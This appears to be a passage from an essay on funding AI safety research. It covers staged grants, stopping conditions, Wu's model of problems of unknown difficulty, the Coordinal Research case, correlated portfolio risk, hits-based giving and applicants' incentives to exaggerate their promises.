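With the unreliable result, half of the agendas that pass are bad, and the funder abandons one good agenda in five. Staging is still better in this example. But if success were worth more than about $153 million, losing those good agendas would cost more than staging saves, and the funder should make the single grant.

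Stopping to decide also takes time. If a review delays the work by six months, the chance of finishing before the deadline falls by 8% at M = 6 and by 15% at M = 3. With a reliable first result, the harm from that delay outweighs the savings only if success is worth more than about $450 million at M = 6, or $235 million at M = 3. The funder can avoid the delay by paying the team to keep working during the review. If six months of work costs $1.5 million, the funder wastes that money 80% of the time, but paying is still worthwhile at M = 6 if success is worth more than about $75 million.

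Reviews also take grantmakers' time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its work. Coefficient Giving now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. According to the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. That is about $130,000 per working day. Staging a $100,000 grant in the example's proportions would save $72,000 on average, but one extra day of review would delay $130,000 of other grants. Staging therefore suits large grants better than small ones.

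Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found AI safety organisations, has three funding levels. Manifund lists them as $200,000 to $2 million, $2 million to $20 million, and $20 million to more than $200 million. The two payments in the example would fit the lower two levels.

ARIA's cancelled machine learning grant is a real example of two-stage funding. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a first-stage budget of £1 million to pay up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. That stage didn't test the research itself, but because ARIA funded it separately, it hadn't spent the other £18 million when it changed its plan. Staging can therefore save money even when the first stage reveals nothing, because circumstances may change before the large payment is due.

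### Writing a stopping condition

A funder should agree on a stopping condition with the team before the grant begins, when neither has spent years on the work. The condition should name a date, a measurable result, a judge and what happens to the money. For the lie detector promised in two years, it might be: "If the monitor catches fewer than five lies in ten by month 48, on a test written by an outside group, the funder will make no further payments and the team will return any unspent money."

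The date should allow for ordinary lateness. Of the nine projects with ratios in the invented records used earlier, stopping work at the promised date would have ended eight, compared with four at one and a half times the promised period and two at twice the period. The funder can set an earlier checkpoint for a smaller result, such as a monitor that works on one simple kind of lie.

The funder should compare the cost of continuing with what further work is likely to achieve, and ignore what it has already spent. Under the widest range of difficulty used earlier, a team that has worked for three years without success has about an 8% chance of succeeding in the next year. If that year costs $2 million, the result must be worth at least $25 million to justify funding it. After nine years, the result must be worth more than $40 million. The chance keeps falling in that model, so if the next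 year isn't worth its cost, later years won't be either.

Funders can't tell whether research is succeeding from conditions on inputs, such as those on the extra $52 million in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, because a team can meet them while its research fails.

### Bad idea or hard problem

A team may miss a target because its approach is wrong, or because the approach is right but the problem is hard, and the miss alone doesn't show which. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) models a researcher who faces this uncertainty. Starting each new approach uses resources. Only some approaches can work, and even those take longer to succeed if the problem is hard.

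If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best strategy is to give each approach a fixed amount of work and never return to it. The best strategy includes going back to abandoned approaches when the difficulty is unknown. Wu discounts later success at a constant rate, which has the same effect as a constant yearly chance that the deadline arrives, so the model can use the same M as the earlier calculations.

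In one of Wu's examples, scaled to M = 3, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound. A sound approach takes 18 months on average if the problem is easy and three years if it is hard, and the two are equally likely at the start. The researcher should work as follows:

| Work | Duration | Chance at the end that the first approach is sound | Chance at the end that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
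| First approach | 3.2 years | 41% | 60% |
| Second approach | 3.2 years | 43% | 69% |
| Both together | 5 months | Falling | – |
| Third approach | From year 6.8 | – | – |

The second approach's failure makes the first look slightly better, because a hard problem becomes a more likely explanation for both failures. It also makes an untried approach look about 7% less likely to succeed soon, while the first approach's prospects hardly change. So returning to the first approach is better than paying to start a third.

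Interpretability may be an example of an abandoned approach becoming worth pursuing again, since several groups returned in 2026 to studying single neurons, which researchers had earlier given up on. A funder who closes an agenda should therefore pay for a record of what the team tried and note what would justify reopening the agenda. Theory is the obvious candidate for such records, since *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

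How long to continue depends on what "hard" means. Wu's researcher never stops looking for new approaches if a hard problem is still solvable, but starts only a limited number if it is impossible. Testing a method on a small case with a known answer gives the funder some evidence about whether the idea is bad or the problem is hard. If the method fails there, the idea is probably bad. If it works there but fails on real models, difficulty is a more likely explanation.

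Wu also studies an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur bears the cost of starting new approaches but receives only part of the reward, so they stay with each approach too long. When the difficulty is known, the best contract in the model offers a larger share for early success. This encourages the entrepreneur to try more approaches at the start, which continue to raise the chance of success later.

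Uncertain difficulty has the opposite effect. Both sides become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, so the investor may have to raise the entrepreneur's share to keep them exploring. In some cases the best contract tolerates early failure or even rewards it. An alignment funder could offer a bonus for early results on problems of familiar difficulty, but keep later rewards high when the problem might be much harder than it looks. The bonus should depend on early delivery, not on an early promised date. The contracts Wu analyses don't include cut-off dates, so the model can't show when to set one.

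### How Coordinal stopped

Coordinal Research is an example of a project whose end has several explanations. Its founder wanted to build a platform where a safety researcher could request an experiment in a sentence and receive a report. The company raised $125,000 in 2025. Early in 2026, after parting with two co-founders, the founder set two final goals: an app that other people could use, and a leading score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks.

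The average RE-Bench score rose from 0.55 to 1.62 in a month, with about $30,000 spent on computing. A score of 1 matches METR's reference solution. But a friend who tried the app in February couldn't work out how to use it. The founder, who was burnt out, decided to stop unless somebody funded the work. In April, Coefficient Giving declined a request for $1 million, citing too little research experience.

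The benchmark result suggests that the technical problem wasn't too hard. But AI companies were building similar tools faster. Anthropic's Claude Code had made an early version of the platform redundant, and newer models soon matched the platform's scores. As with ARIA's grant, the larger payment might have funded something that would soon have existed anyway.

A funder could have learned much of this sooner. The founder thinks the benchmark work should have come six to ten months earlier. A first-stage grant could have required that work. It could also have required a trial with an outside user, which would have cost almost nothing and tested whether anyone would adopt the platform.

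The founder also argues that a small grant can do harm by keeping a team going without paying for enough work to succeed. More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't have paid two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason to calculate what the first result will cost and pay for all of it, because funders learn nothing about the agenda from a first stage too small to produce its result.

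### Bets that fail together

A funder with several agendas also has to consider how their failures are related. As with Resolution's research bets, a shared assumption lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. In this table, each of five agendas has a 20% chance of success. Any shared assumption has a 40% chance of being true, and the agendas that rely on it then succeed half the time:

| Portfolio of five | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
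|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 67% |
| Three share one assumption and two share another | 1 | 54% |
| All share one assumption | 1 | 39% |

Whether this is a problem depends on how much a second success would add. If the agendas are tests for five different dangers, their benefits add up, so the expected total is the same in every row. If they are five ways to solve one problem, the first success provides most of the benefit, so the last row is much worse.

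In that case, a sixth agenda that relies on the same assumption would raise the chance of at least one success by only 0.6 percentage points. A new agenda with the same 20% chance but an unrelated assumption would raise it by 12 points, so a funder could accept a much lower estimate of its benefit.

An assumption is also more valuable to test when several agendas share it. If the five agendas cost $10 million each and the funder would otherwise back them all, an experiment that showed whether the assumption is true would have a 60% chance of finding it false and saving $50 million, so it would be worth up to $30 million.

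Agendas that look different may still share a risk of failure. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a portfolio that ranges from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. That range protects against the failure of one discipline's methods, but projects in different fields could all depend on access to the newest models. In Wu's model, the failure of one approach makes other approaches to the same problem less promising, even when the ideas have nothing in common, because they all face the same difficulty.

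Losing confidence in one project can also make the untried ones look better, as in the search modeled in *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024). For example, if exactly one of three methods must work and each is equally likely, ruling one out raises the chance of each of the others from a third to a half. Alignment researchers don't know that any method on their list will work, so it is safer to assume that the methods share a difficulty. After several failures on one problem, a funder should usually lower its estimates of the remaining approaches' chances.

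### Hits-based giving

The main objection to such heavy discounts is that they could eliminate the few grants that matter most, since a small number of enormous successes may account for most of what philanthropy achieves. Karnofsky (2016) set out this view for Open Philanthropy in *Hits-based giving*. Open Philanthropy would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit was high enough. By this reasoning, a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one that will certainly prevent 500.

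Karnofsky's examples include Katharine McCormick, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, and the Rockefeller Foundation, whose agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution. A funder who required strong evidence or expert agreement might have rejected both projects. Karnofsky therefore opposes any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest successes, and multiplying every promise by 0.3 could have that effect.

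The test uses expected value, as Karnofsky does, so long odds alone don't rule out an agenda. A 1% chance of success is enough if success is worth more than 100 times the cost. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the records used to estimate f. Suppose 49 agendas in 50 deliver 0.3 of what they promised and the other delivers 30 times its promise. The average f is then about 0.9, but 63% of the time a review of 23 grants would include none of the big successes, and its estimate would be 0.3.

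Only modest proposals can exceed their promises by that much, though. A tool built for one laboratory might become standard everywhere, but a team that promises to solve alignment can't deliver 30 times that. An ambitious alignment proposal usually already includes an outsized success in its promised benefit, so the funder should still discount that figure.

The discount for delay also still applies to a potential hit, because alignment research has a deadline and Karnofsky's examples did not.

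Supporters of hits-based giving have a better case against staging. Karnofsky recommends backing strong leaders with few or no conditions, and the best ideas may look like failures at their first review. In the earlier example with an unreliable first result, the single grant is better than staged funding if success is worth more than $153 million. A funder should make a large unconditional grant only after writing down how much success would be worth and why an early result would be misleading, because otherwise it could defend almost any rejected agenda as a possible hit.

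Staging can also help a funder find more successes. With $100 million, a funder could make ten single grants of $10 million and expect two successes. If the first result is reliable, staging the grants would let it fund about 36 agendas and expect about seven successes. The funder would need to find 36 equally good agendas and enough grantmakers to review them.

### How applicants respond to a discount

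Applicants who know the discount can inflate the benefits they promise, just as they can understate their schedules. Suppose a funder halves every promised benefit (f = 0.5) and backs any agenda if the result is at least 5. A team that promises 6 and will deliver 6 scores 3, so the funder rejects it. A team that promises 12 but will deliver only 3 scores 6 and is funded. The funder later finds that grantees delivered a quarter of what they promised. If it lowers f to 0.25, applicants have to promise at least 20 to be funded.

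Competition for funding strengthens the temptation. UK AISI chose its 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and Manifund reports that the first round of grantmaking.ai, a public funding platform, backed 33 of 581. Coordinal's founder thought that estimates of how much a project would reduce existential risk meant little and refused to make them up, but later concluded that supplying them would probably have been wiser.

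A funder can reduce the reward for exaggeration by basing f on each applicant's own published record. Suppose exaggeration raises a team's chance of a grant from 40% to 60%, but the chance falls to 10% for every later application once the results of a funded project expose the exaggeration. A rejected proposal produces no results, so the team can exaggerate again without having been exposed. Over two applications, an honest team can expect 0.8 grants and an exaggerating team 0.9. Over three, the honest team can expect 1.2 and the exaggerating team 1.1. Using published records therefore deters exaggeration more among established organisations than among new teams that may apply only once.

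Scored forecasts can work sooner, because a team can make several within one grant. Suppose a team believes it has a 40% chance of reaching a milestone. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 if it reports 40% and 0.40 if it reports 80%. On a single milestone, the exaggerated forecast would still score better 40% of the time, but over ten such independent milestones, exaggerating would score better only about 5% of the time. The funder should choose the milestones, since a team could otherwise pick easy ones, and the scores have to affect later grants.

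Publishing reviewers' judgements would also show which reviewers are too easily impressed. *We're building grantmaking.ai* invites experts to give their opinions publicly and build a track record. EA Funds describes its new Transformative AI Fund as "tolerant of failure" and promises quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why. It plans to publish the first before the end of 2026. These reports would be more useful for estimating f if they also recorded what each applicant had promised.
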